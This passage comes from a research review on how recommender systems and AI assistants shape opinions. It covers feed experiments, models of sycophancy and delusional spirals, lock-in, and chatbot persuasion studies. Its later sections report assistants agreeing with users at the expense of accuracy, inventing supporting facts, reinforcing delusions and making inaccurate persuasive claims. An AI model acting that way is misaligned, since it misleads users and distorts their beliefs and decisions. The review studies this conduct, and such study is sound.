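The algorithm showed more posts by conservatives and political activists and fewer by news organizations. People who switched it on also followed more conservative activists. Even their chronological feeds then contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Recommendations had therefore changed which accounts people heard from, much as users in Zhao and colleagues' model follow accounts whose posts are recommended to them. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that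 this is why switching the algorithm off didn't reverse its effects. But people who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways that the surveys didn't measure.

This is good evidence that a real recommender can change opinions, but weaker evidence for the models' main prediction, that personalization makes people more extreme in the direction they already lean, because the algorithm promoted conservative content to both sides. The effect came mostly from Republicans and independents. Among Democrats, the conservative share of political posts rose from 5.4% to 9.3%, but their views hardly changed. Models of mere exposure predict that they would move towards this content, and models of strong biased assimilation predict that they would move away from it. The Democrats' response fits bounded-confidence models, in which people ignore opinions far from their own,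 but the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably.

### Hostile posts

Other experiments changed the tone of the political content users saw. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,256 X users during the 2024 election campaign. A browser extension reordered their feeds for a week, using a language model to detect posts that expressed hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic practices.

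One experiment moved these posts down the feed, which reduced exposure by 91%. Participants then felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). The other experiment added such posts, which raised exposure by 23%, and participants felt 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues equate these changes with about three years of the recent trend in US partisan hostility. Effects on anger and sadness appeared in surveys inside the feed but not in the survey afterwards, and nobody measured whether the change in warmth lasted.

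A researcher commenting for Science Media Centre Spain argued that this result helps reconcile the mixed evidence, because experiments that only adjust ideological exposure often have little effect, while those that target animosity have a measurable one. The models in the earlier sections describe opinions on issues and have no variable for hostility between groups, so they can't represent two people who keep their views on taxes but come to dislike each other more.

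### Twenty-three minutes of video

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues built a copy of YouTube's interface and ran four experiments with 8,883 people. In three of them, participants saw a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more from lists of recommendations. A balanced system offered two videos from each side, while a slanted system offered three from the side of the video just watched and one from the other. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average.

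The slanted system changed what people watched but hardly changed their attitudes. The only significant effects on policy views, both in the same study, were 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video, on a scale from 0 to 1. The fourth experiment assigned people fixed sequences of videos about the minimum wage. Sequences that became more extreme had no more effect than sequences of constant extremity.

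The slant was milder than it seems, because the system based its recommendations on the latest video. Someone who picked at random would choose a video from the starting side 75% of the time at the first choice, 62.5% at the second, 56% at the third and 53% at the fourth. On average, that is 12 percentage points more than under the balanced system, or about half a video out of four. With Rossi and colleagues' example weights, this would change an opinion by about 0.03 on the study's scale. The experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04, so they could barely test an update rule that strong. With weights a hundredth as large, the change would be less than 0.001.

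Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't rule out effects of months or years of exposure, or effects on a small vulnerable group. The feedback loop had little time to run, and the system had little data to learn from because it didn't use participants' earlier viewing.

### Displayed ratings

The largest effects come from laboratory experiments. *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022) reviews experiments in which people saw a predicted rating before rating a film, television programme, song or joke. The experimenters had secretly raised or lowered some of the predictions. Each extra star in the prediction raised people's own ratings by about 0.35 stars on a five-star scale, even for something they had just watched. For songs, an extra star raised the amount people would pay by almost 20%, even after they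 had listened to a sample.

Adomavicius and colleagues call this preference pollution, because the ratings that the recommender learns from partly reflect its own predictions. But the error shrinks as the ratings feed back into the predictions. Suppose a person would give 3 stars to films of a certain kind, the system predicts 4, and each reported rating becomes the next prediction. The ratings are then 3.35, 3.12 and 3.04, because each keeps only 35% of the previous prediction's error. The error would grow only if ratings shifted by more than one star for each star of error in the prediction.

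Lists of recommended items without predicted ratings produced no detectable bias. The effect therefore seems to come from the displayed number rather than the recommendation itself. The models in the earlier sections don't include such a number. Little research had examined whether the shift lasts even a day, so it may be a change in what people report more than a change in taste.

### The amplification paradox

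Studies of extreme content on YouTube seem to contradict each other. Several automated audits, in which bots watch one recommended video after another, found that the recommendations lead to increasingly partisan or conspiratorial content. Studies of real people's browsing records found that people mostly reach extreme videos through other websites or channels they subscribe to, and don't watch more of them late in long sessions. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) presents a model that produces both findings.

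The model has 600 users, ordered from left to right, and 600 videos in five political categories. The two extreme categories contain 75 videos each, and each category appeals to only a small group of users. In each round, the recommender offers each user 20 unseen videos, favouring those watched by the ten users with the most similar histories. Users choose among the 20 with probability proportional to each video's utility, or how much it appeals to them. Each user's utilities stay fixed.

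A recommender of this kind favours small categories with devoted viewers. If ten similar users have each watched 45 of the 75 far-right videos, the average far-right video scores 0.6. If ten others have each watched 50 of the 200 centrist videos, the average centrist video scores 0.25.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues first simulated the audits, with users who picked at random. The share of extreme content in the recommendations rose wherever users started. For those who started with a far-right video, the far-right share rose from about 13% to 17% over 20 rounds. When users chose by utility instead, those who started in the centre rarely saw extreme videos. Across all starting points, users never watched more extreme content than they would have chosen from the whole catalogue without a recommender.

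A simplified example shows why bots and real users differ. Suppose extreme videos appeal to Gita a tenth as much as any other video. If 3 of her 20 recommendations are extreme, a bot picks one 15% of the time, but Gita does so only 0.3/17.3 = 1.7% of the time. Her history then resembles that of people who avoid such videos, so the system offers her fewer. Once it offers one in 20, she picks it 0.5% of the time. If she chose from the whole catalogue, where 150 of the 600 videos are extreme, she would pick one 3.2% of the time, so the recommender has reduced her exposure to them.

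The model shows that both sets of findings can be correct and that a bot's path is poor evidence about a person's, but it doesn't show that YouTube works this way. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues tested one set of parameters and compared their result to an existence proof. The explanation also depends on tastes staying fixed. If watching an extreme video made Gita like the next one more, as in Jiang and colleagues' click rule, her 1.7% could grow instead of shrinking.

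### Why the effects are small

Short exposure explains some of the null results, but even brief exposure can change attitudes. Liu and colleagues reviewed a decade of experiments in the same journal and found a median exposure of 101 seconds, often with strong effects. The 23 minutes of exposure in their own study would have been enough to detect ordinary persuasion, though not effects that build up slowly. Short exposure is much less likely to explain the null results from three months on Facebook.

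In Rossi and colleagues' model, strong prior views correspond to a large weight on the prejudice, so recommendations should change them less. The evidence from X and YouTube fits this prediction. On X, views on current events changed but partisanship didn't. In the YouTube experiments, both significant effects concerned the minimum wage, which divides the parties less than gun control does. However, another study on the minimum wage found no such effects.

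**Other sources of information.** If Facebook supplied only a third of a person's political information, the predicted effect of Nyhan and colleagues' treatment would fall from 0.25 to 0.08 standard deviations, which is too small for the data to rule out. Gauthier and colleagues note that a 2018 experiment in which people left Facebook reduced political polarization. This explanation would make the update rule consistent with the data, but it would also mean that a recommender controls much less of the information that changes people than the models assume.

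The simulated populations in Davidson and Ye's model of a short-video feed probably change too quickly, because the update rule is too strong. One video at a stance of 0.5 moves a neutral user to 0.225, and one at −0.5 moves them to −0.225. The gap of 0.45 between these two users equals 0.225 on the scale of the YouTube study by Liu and colleagues. In that experiment, the starting video had effects of at most about 0.12, even though it also influenced which videos moderates watched next. The simulated effect of a single video is therefore about twice the largest effect measured.

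### Which models the evidence reaches

Models in which content pulls people towards it while their starting view holds them back have some support, but with much weaker effects than in their published examples. People on X moved towards the content they saw, and so did moderates in the YouTube experiments. Rossi and colleagues' distinctive prediction, that early luck can lead identical readers to opposite sides, has not been tested. Researchers could test it by giving new users randomly chosen first articles, letting the recommender adapt, and comparing the users' opinions months later.

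The evidence on biased assimilation is mixed. On a single issue, the strong form of the rule gives a message and its exact opposite the same effect. Moderates in the YouTube experiments who started with a conservative video ended up more conservative than those who started with a liberal one, which shouldn't happen if the two videos are opposites. The null result on Facebook is close to what the rule predicts, because replacing like-minded posts with opposing ones would change nothing under the rule, and the combined share of posts from the two sides fell only from 74% to 64%. But the Facebook experiment alone can't distinguish people who are polarized by posts from both sides from people who are affected by neither.

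No field experiment covered here tests whether interests grow without limit, as they do in the models by Jiang and colleagues and by Kalimeris and colleagues. The Facebook experiment that demoted borderline videos measured exposure and interactions, not preferences. Browsing records count against a general drift towards extreme political content, but an interest in cooking or cycling could strengthen for years without appearing in them. The field experiments that measured attitudes all concerned US politics, where prior views are unusually strong. Tastes in music or films may be easier to change.

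The experiments mostly can't test models of whole populations, because they changed the feeds of scattered individuals while their friends and the creators they watched behaved as before. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* reports that people felt worse about their political opponents after reading tweets selected by Twitter's engagement-based algorithm than after reading a chronological feed. It also points out that ranking may influence attitudes indirectly, by rewarding creators for certain kinds of content. Since the control group sees that content too, comparing the two groups can't reveal this effect. To measure it, a platform would have to change its algorithm for an entire community, including its creators, and compare that community with others.

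## Which parts of these models apply to language-model assistants?

The four-part loop from the first section also fits a language-model assistant such as ChatGPT, but the items, the feedback and the policy work differently than on a video platform.

A recommender picks from items that already exist, whereas an assistant writes its reply on request, so its options are whatever the model is likely to write. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) draws a similar distinction between search engines, which filter existing pages, and language models, which generate new content. Someone looking for support for a hunch can therefore get it from an assistant even if nobody has published any.

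Instead of clicking, users of assistants rate replies, choose between two versions, and write back to ask for a shorter text, point out a mistake or object. This feedback is richer than a click but hard to interpret, because a new message may correct the last reply or move on.

Companies train an assistant's model on ratings from many users, so one person's ratings barely affect that person's own replies. Some assistants also keep a memory of each user, which affects only that user's replies. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) contrast the shared model with recommenders, which optimize for each user separately. They argue that personalizing assistants would only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones.

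### How an assistant learns one person's preferences

The closest link between a recommender and an assistant is a system that summarizes product reviews. *PREFER* (Roy, Capponi and Goyal, 2026) represents each review sentence as a vector of how much it concerns each of several aspects, such as durability or price. It estimates each shopper's preferences as a vector over the same aspects, with entries that sum to 1. The system picks sentences whose vectors have a high inner product with the shopper's, avoids repetition and adds some randomness early on. A language model then rewrites the chosen sentences as a summary, which the shopper rates.

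A rating above the shopper's usual level raises the weights of the aspects the summary emphasizes. Suppose the estimated weights are 0.40 for sound, 0.30 for durability and 0.30 for price, and the summary is 20% about sound, 70% about durability and 10% about price. The shopper rates it 0.9, which is 0.3 above their usual 0.6. With a learning rate of 1, the standard update for this method multiplies the weights by $e^{0.3 \times 0.2}$, $e^{0.3 \times 0.7}$ and $e^{0.3 \times 0.1}$ and rescales them, so durability rises to 0.335. The next summary will probably say more about durability. A minimum weight keeps any aspect from disappearing permanently.

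Other systems keep notes instead of a vector. In Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, an assistant asks Kate which drink she prefers, notes "Coke", and corrects the note when she says that she prefers tea when sleepy. If her tastes change $K$ times in $T$ requests, a share $\gamma$ of requests is ambiguous, and the assistant asks $k$ questions with $m$ possible answers about each of those, the expected number of errors is at most a constant times

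$$K + \gamma T m^{-k}$$

With 1,000 requests, 20% of them ambiguous, five changes and two four-way questions, this expression equals 17.5. If an assistant never accepts corrections, its number of errors grows in proportion to $T$.

Conversation alone can also serve as feedback. Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, record a model's activations (the numbers it computes while writing) during its first reply and again after the user asks for changes. They average the difference over many conversations and add this average to the activations when the model answers a new question. With 40 simulated users, this raised a model's Elo rating, a score based on paired comparisons, from 1,364 to 1,605. By the usual Elo formula, the adjusted replies would win about 80% of comparisons with the original ones.

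Current assistants are poor at this kind of learning. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on sequences of everyday tasks for 56 invented users whose preferences changed along the way. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best of the models tested without extended reasoning, averaged 0.46 out of 1 with the whole history available and 0.43 when it relied on its own notes.

All four projects allow for users' preferences to change, but not because of the assistant. If people come to like what they often see, Kate could end up preferring whatever the assistant usually brings her, and counting errors would make this look like success.

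### What the earlier results predict

Each earlier result gives a prediction about assistants that holds only under a condition on how people react.

| If the assistant... | it resembles... | and the models predict that... | provided that... |
|---|---|---|---|
| agrees with each user | an item chosen to match existing views, as in Jiang and colleagues' model of growing interests | views grow stronger | people take agreement as a reward or as new evidence |
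| gives everyone the same answers | a message sent to all, as in Hązła and colleagues' model of a population that splits | two opposed camps form | people move away from answers they dislike |
| gives only a few kinds of answer | a small catalogue, as in Dean and Morgenstern's model of personal recommendations | tastes gather around those answers | people come to like what they see |
| learns from users whom it has influenced | creators who follow their audience, as in the models by Lin and colleagues and by Wei and colleagues | answers and tastes lose variety together | nothing outside the loop, such as fixed human-written data, holds the answers in place |
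| has a memory that is hard to change | a fixed rating history, as in Dean, Rich and Recht's work on user control | the user can reach fewer kinds of answer | new feedback can't outweigh or delete old entries |

The first prediction reverses if agreement only draws people towards a position they already hold. In the models by Rossi and colleagues and by Lanzetti and colleagues, an article that perfectly matches a reader's opinion does not itself move that opinion. The second prediction changes to convergence if people move towards every answer, even those they strongly dislike.

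An assistant can't fully meet the conditions in both the first and second rows, because agreeing with everyone means telling different people different things. A shared model acts like a shared message only where its answers don't depend on who is asking. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, found that they mostly validated users' inflated views of themselves. Prompts expressing such views produced nearly twice as much sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy) as unethical proposals did. The audit also describes a cycle in which users return for more validation, but it didn't measure this.

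The size of an assistant's catalogue depends on how many different positions it takes, so a thousand differently worded essays that recommend the same compromise count as one item.

An assistant's memory can reduce reachability. Suppose the assistant stores −1 whenever a user asks for a shorter reply and +1 for a longer one, and uses the average to set reply length. After 20 requests for brevity, a user who now wants detail must ask 21 times before the average turns positive. Six requests are enough if the assistant averages only the last ten, and one is enough if the user deletes the old entries.

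### Where the comparison fails

An assistant's user sets the topic, so an assistant can't turn someone who only asks about cooking into a history enthusiast, as Dean and Morgenstern's recommender can. Results about which topics interest people therefore apply less well to assistants than results about people's opinions on the topics they raise. Users' questions can still be slanted. Batista and Griffiths cite research in which people searched for "caffeine health risks" instead of "caffeine health effects" and didn't correct for the slant in the results.

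An assistant can also give reasons and, if the user rejects a point, respond to that objection. A fixed item vector does not describe this exchange.

Finally, people ask assistants factual questions that have right answers. Closeness to the starting point, one of Dean and Morgenstern's measures, is a bad standard for beliefs about vaccines, because moving far from a mistaken view is an improvement. Models designed for assistants therefore usually include a true state of the world and measure whether the user's beliefs get closer to it.

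### Agreement mistaken for evidence

Batista and Griffiths model a user who reasons perfectly, by Bayes' rule, but doesn't realize that the assistant selects its evidence to agree. The user holds a belief $p(h)$ over possible hypotheses and states one, $h^*$, with probability equal to their belief in it. An unbiased assistant would reply with data from the real world. The agreeable one replies with data drawn as if $h^*$ were true, and the user updates:

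$$p(h \mid d) \propto p(d \mid h)\,p(h)$$

Batista and Griffiths prove that, averaged over the possible statements and replies, the user's belief after the reply equals the belief before it. On average, the conversation brings users no closer to the truth, but individual users grow more certain.

Suppose Hana wonders whether a herbal tea helps people sleep. A report is favourable with probability 0.6 if the tea works and 0.4 if it doesn't. She starts at 50%, and one favourable report raises her belief that it works to 60%. The next report is then favourable with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. It will either raise her belief to 69% or lower it to 50%, so her expected belief after reading it is still 60%.

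Her belief is a martingale, like the angle between two people in the model by Hązła and colleagues. It must eventually approach 0 or 1, and the probability that it approaches 1 equals her starting belief. Someone who starts out 30% convinced therefore has a 30% chance of ending up certain that the tea works, whether or not it does.

The exact balance depends on how people state their views. If Hana always stated the hypothesis she thought more likely, then 67% of the time a belief of 60% would turn into certainty that the tea works.

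### Spirals with truthful assistants and forewarned users

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models an assistant that is agreeable only some of the time. In each round, the user states a view drawn from their current belief, and the assistant privately draws two facts about the world. With probability $\pi$, it replies with whatever best supports the stated view, inventing a fact if necessary. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random, which the user assumes it always does.

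Chandra and colleagues used the same probabilities as in Hana's example and simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of $\pi$. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user became at least 99% sure of the false view. A user who starts undecided needs 12 more supporting replies than opposing ones to become that sure.

Spirals were very rare at $\pi = 0$, significantly more common even at $\pi = 0.1$, and happened in half the conversations at $\pi = 1$. Chandra and colleagues cite tests that found $\pi$ to be 50–70% for leading models in 2025. An assistant that invented facts without regard to the user's view caused fewer spirals, so agreement adds to the harm of false information.

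At $\pi = 1$, early luck matters in much the same way as in Rossi and colleagues' model. Under the simulation's rules, an undecided user who first says that the tea works ends up certain of it about 74% of the time and certain of the opposite the rest of the time.

Forbidding the assistant to invent facts reduces spirals but doesn't prevent them. Suppose the tea doesn't work, and each true report is favourable with probability 0.4. If Hana says it works, an agreeable assistant can find a favourable report among its two true reports with probability 1 − 0.6² = 64%. If she says it doesn't, she gets a favourable report only when both are favourable, which happens 16% of the time. With $\pi = 1$, once she is more than 71% convinced that the tea works, the next report is more likely to be favourable than unfavourable. An assistant with five true reports to choose from could support her false claim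 92% of the time.

Chandra and colleagues also studied a user who knows that the assistant may be agreeable and estimates $\pi$ during the conversation. This user spiraled much less often, but for $\pi$ from 0.1 to 0.5 still spiraled significantly more often than with an impartial assistant. The rate declined from $\pi = 0.6$ upwards because users could detect very frequent agreement. These users spiraled more often with the truthful assistant than with the one that invents facts, probably because selecting among true facts is harder to detect.

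This last result is limited because a user who reasons perfectly with a correct model of the assistant can only rarely become very sure of something false. The user starts by treating all values of $\pi$ as equally likely. Averaged over those values, the probability of ever reaching 99% confidence in the false view is at most 1 in 99, by a standard martingale inequality. The finding about forewarned users therefore concerns small rates of spiralling, which Chandra and colleagues consider important because chatbots have so many users. Large rates in this model require users who mistake agreement for impartial evidence.

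### A threshold for self-sustaining belief

Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, write the loop as a differential equation. The state $H$ is the log-odds of the false view, so 0 means 50% and 4.6 means 99%. If the person leans towards neither view without the assistant, then

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = aH - 2r \sinh H$$

The term with $r$ pulls the belief back to undecided. The gain $a$ is how strongly the assistant echoes the user multiplied by how much the user likes flattery. If $a$ is below $2r$, every belief returns to 50%. If $a$ is above $2r$, the undecided state becomes unstable and two stable states appear, one on each side, as in the click rule with fading interest in the section on extreme interests.

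Whether these states are extreme, as Ghosh and colleagues call them, depends on the gain. With $r = 0.5$, the threshold is 1. The stable beliefs are 84% or 16% at a gain of 1.5 and 90% or 10% at a gain of 2. A stable belief of 99% requires a gain of about 10.8.

Outside evidence adds a constant push towards the true view. At a gain of 1.5, a push of 0.33 removes the false stable state, while at a gain of 2, a push of 0.90 is needed. But if the assistant picks evidence in proportion to the user's belief, the evidence increases the gain. Citations therefore help only if something other than the user's opinion determines which ones appear. The paper estimates neither $a$ nor $r$ from real users.

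### Influence measured in chat logs

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) fits a model to 390,447 messages from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. A language model labelled each message as endorsing a delusion or not. In the fitted model, each delusional message raises the log-odds that later messages are delusional, and the effect fades with each turn.

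| Influence | Initial strength (log-odds) | Turns until it halves | Average size in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on self | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Users' effect on the chatbot is strong but brief. It falls from 5.68 to about 0.06 after three turns, when the chatbot's effect on its own messages is still about 0.56. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the chatbot's consistency with its earlier replies did more to sustain delusions than the user and chatbot agreeing with each other. An assistant that agreed once may therefore keep agreeing after the user has begun to doubt. The recommender models don't include this effect, because a video doesn't change to stay consistent with the previous one.

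A model without any influence from chatbot to user fitted the data much worse, but this doesn't prove that the chatbots caused the delusions. A topic that lasts for several turns could produce similar patterns, and Mehta and colleagues caution that there may be hidden causes. About a third of the user messages labelled delusional were not delusional in the majority judgment of human raters. All 19 people had volunteered their logs for a study of harm, so the coefficients may not describe ordinary users.

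Newer chatbots still show the assistant's side of the loop. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested current models on 677 conversation histories from 18 people who reported such spirals, and the models showed the associated behaviours. Because the histories were fixed, the test measured how the models reply, not how the replies change people.

### One assistant that learns from everyone

Qiu and colleagues study the shared layer of the policy, in which one assistant learns from all users and advises all of them. In their model, each user tries to estimate an unknown quantity, such as the effect of a policy, and makes one noisy measurement per round. The assistant forms its own estimate from the users' estimates, and users then read it. Both sides wrongly treat what they read as independent evidence.

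The model tracks precision, a measure of certainty that rises by one with each measurement if we choose suitable units. Let $u_t$ be a user's precision, $a_t$ the assistant's, and $N-1$ the number of users. If the assistant makes no measurements of its own, then

$$u_{t+1} = (t+1) + \lambda_2 a_t, \qquad a_{t+1} = (N-1)\,\lambda_1 u_t$$

where $\lambda_1$ is the assistant's trust in each user and $\lambda_2$ is each user's trust in the assistant. A user's certainty returns to them after two rounds, multiplied by $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$. If this product is at most 1, beliefs converge to the truth. If it is above 1, they almost surely converge to a wrong value, and the users become ever more certain of it. Qiu and colleagues call this state lock-in. Their theorem is printed for users' private estimates, which always converge to the truth, but the proof concerns the combined beliefs.

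With 100 users and both trust values at 0.2, their product is 4. After 20 rounds, each user is as certain as if they had seen about 930,000 measurements, although the users together have made only 2,000.

In the theorem, a "wrong" belief is one that is not exactly right, so the error can be small. In the example, the shared belief's typical error is about 6% of a single measurement's, as if everyone had stopped measuring after two or three rounds. It is this small because the 100 people make independent mistakes, which mostly cancel out. Lock-in would do more damage if people shared the same early mistake, a case the model excludes.

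The condition for lock-in is also harder to meet than it looks. Qiu and colleagues note that with 100 users, trust values above 0.1 are enough, but also that people tend to give each opinion less weight in larger groups. If the assistant gives all users a combined weight of 1, $\lambda_1$ is $1/(N-1)$ and the product is $\lambda_2$. Lock-in then requires users to trust the assistant more than themselves.

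They also simulated 100 users with a language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. Each user held an opinion on a contested question from an online debate forum and consulted an "authority" that could read the group's opinions. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. The instructions probably contributed to this, because they required an unambiguous stance in fewer than ten words and forbade calling the issue complex. The same model played the authority and every user, and no new evidence entered the conversations.

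### Diversity in a year of chat data

Qiu and colleagues looked for the loop in real use by analysing WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT over one year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them all in a tree, and focused on those about morality, politics or religion. Their diversity measure is 1 if the concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are identical.

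If models learn from users and then influence them, the diversity of value-laden concepts in conversations should fall faster after each update to a version trained on newer human data. On the main measure, the trend turned significantly downwards at all three updates with usable data. Over the whole year, however, diversity fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5-turbo. In a separate analysis of the most active 1% of users, which controlled for user identity, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after updates, but only two of the results were significant.

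Qiu and colleagues describe this as early-stage evidence, since something else may have changed around the same dates. A new version may also attract different tasks because its abilities differ, even if it learned nothing from users' opinions. The data record what people wrote to the assistant, not what they believed. A user who stops asking about religion and starts asking for help with spreadsheets lowers the diversity of value-laden messages without changing their beliefs.

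## Do people who use AI assistants change as the models would predict?

Unlike chat logs, experiments can measure beliefs directly by asking people for their views before and after they talk to a chatbot. Researchers have run several large ones since 2025. Most measure beliefs and attitudes, such as support for a policy or confidence in a decision. The few that measure preferences mostly ask whether people would rather talk to a person or a chatbot.

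### Agreement and certainty

If people take agreement as a reward or as evidence, an agreeable chatbot should strengthen their views. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made participants' attitudes more extreme and raised their certainty, while a disagreeable chatbot lowered both. The chatbot's one-sided facts explained these changes, and its validation explained why people enjoyed the conversations. Participants also regarded the sycophantic chatbot as unbiased, the same mistake that users make in Batista and Griffiths's model.

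The researchers had instructed these chatbots to agree or disagree. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) point out in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that standard models without such instructions had no effect on attitudes in the same experiments. In their own experiment, 1,510 US adults each faced ten of 30 tasks, such as dividing $3 with a stranger, investing money or estimating a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided at once, after a three-minute chat with an ordinary chatbot, or after a chat with one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. The table shows the gap between the final choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions.

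| Before deciding | Chatbot arguments that supported the user's leaning | Gap between the two groups (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| No chat | | 1.03 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 62% | 0.81 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 77% | 1.00 |

The ordinary chatbot favoured the user's side but still narrowed the gap by about a fifth. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had predicted that the gap would widen. A more sycophantic chatbot neither narrowed nor widened the gap compared with no chat. Across tasks and conditions, each additional percentage point in the share of arguments supporting the user widened the gap by 0.011 standard deviations. If that trend continues, a chatbot would widen the gap only when more than about 80% of its arguments supported the user.

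Conlon and Schwardmann think the ordinary chatbot had this effect because it raised arguments that users had overlooked. On tasks with a correct answer, errors fell by 0.12 standard deviations. Participants' certainty that they had chosen well rose by 0.12 to 0.14, and it rose more after the more sycophantic chat, which reduced errors by less. People therefore became surer of more moderate choices. Batista and Griffiths's model can't describe this, because it uses a single probability for both how extreme a belief is and how certain the person is.

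Batista and Griffiths also ran an experiment, in which 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. Conlon and Schwardmann read it as evidence that AI use may heighten confirmation bias.

Harmful agreement seems more likely when people ask AI assistants about personal conflicts. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models on posts describing disputes in which an online community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. In an experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who had the sycophantic one felt 25% more "in the right" and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. In two further experiments with 1,605 people, participants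 read one reply about an imagined conflict. Compared with the first experiment, the differences were two to three times as large for willingness to repair the relationship and about twice as large for feeling in the right.

Cheng and colleagues had no group without AI, so part of the difference may come from the non-sycophantic chatbot lowering people's confidence. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one, which presented several perspectives without taking sides. Among 1,099 participants, one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

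The models also predict that the effect builds up with repetition. In the main study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 1,364 people either used no AI or talked to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot every other day for three weeks. Participants' certainty stayed flat or fell slightly, and did not differ between the sycophantic and neutral groups. But participants discussed various personal matters, and the chatbot started each session with no memory of earlier ones, so it couldn't keep returning to one belief, as the chatbots did in the logs that Mehta and colleagues analysed.

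Research on biased judgment comes closer to showing a full feedback loop. According to *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), a 2025 study by Glickman and Sharot found that interaction between people and AI can amplify small biases. The 2026 paper's own experiments use groups of only language models and leave groups that mix people and models to later work.

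Agreement can reinforce itself through training only if users also reward it. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try the three kinds of chatbot without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because they felt it understood them. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. People may like agreement only up to a point. Conlon and Schwardmann also found no clear rise in sycophancy over time across 54 other models.

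The experiments therefore support the reinforcement prediction within a single conversation, for chatbots that agree strongly and present one side. In the broadest test, ordinary chatbots made people's decisions more moderate. No experiment covered here shows whether a chatbot's agreement keeps strengthening the same belief over months.

### Arguments that people reject at first

Under Hązła and colleagues' geometric rule, people move away from messages they disagree with, so nobody can persuade an opponent directly. But people have repeatedly moved toward the view of a chatbot that disagreed with them. In a 2024 experiment by Costello and coauthors, talking with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months.

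*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test so far, with 76,977 UK adults. Participants in the treatment groups talked for an average of nine minutes to one of 19 language models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Compared with a control group, they moved 9.4 points towards the model's position on a 100-point scale. Those who had initially disagreed moved 15.2 points.

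Mere-exposure models predict this pattern because people who disagree with the position have more room to move toward it. Bounded-confidence models don't, since the people furthest from the position should ignore it.

A 200-word text by a language model shifted opinions by 6 to 7 points on average, and a conversation with the same model shifted them about 3 points more. Under the geometric rule, opponents would move away from the message's position about as much as supporters moved toward it, so the average shift would be near zero unless supporters greatly outnumbered opponents.

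Hackenburg and colleagues also tested moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own moral values and is an indirect approach of the kind Hązła and colleagues describe. It persuaded people less than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. Telling the model to give facts and evidence worked best, shifting people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the simple instruction. Giving models information about the participant added only 0.4 points on average. An assistant that gave everyone the same arguments could therefore persuade people almost as well as one that tailored its arguments to each person.

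When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o followed the instruction to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. People who are persuaded by an argument therefore don't necessarily end up with more accurate beliefs.

*Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) covers presidential elections in the United States and Poland and a federal election in Canada. In the US experiment, more than 2,300 people talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai (*AI chatbots can persuade voters*, 2025) put the shift at 2 to 3 points out of 100 and say the chatbots were better at persuading opponents than at mobilizing supporters. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, a chatbot that backed the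 participant's own candidate had little effect. This is weak evidence against reinforcement, since committed supporters are already near the top of the scale.

The smaller shifts in this experiment fit the role of prejudice in Rossi and colleagues' model, because most voters probably had firmer views about Harris and Trump than the UK participants had about an issue drawn from a list of 707.

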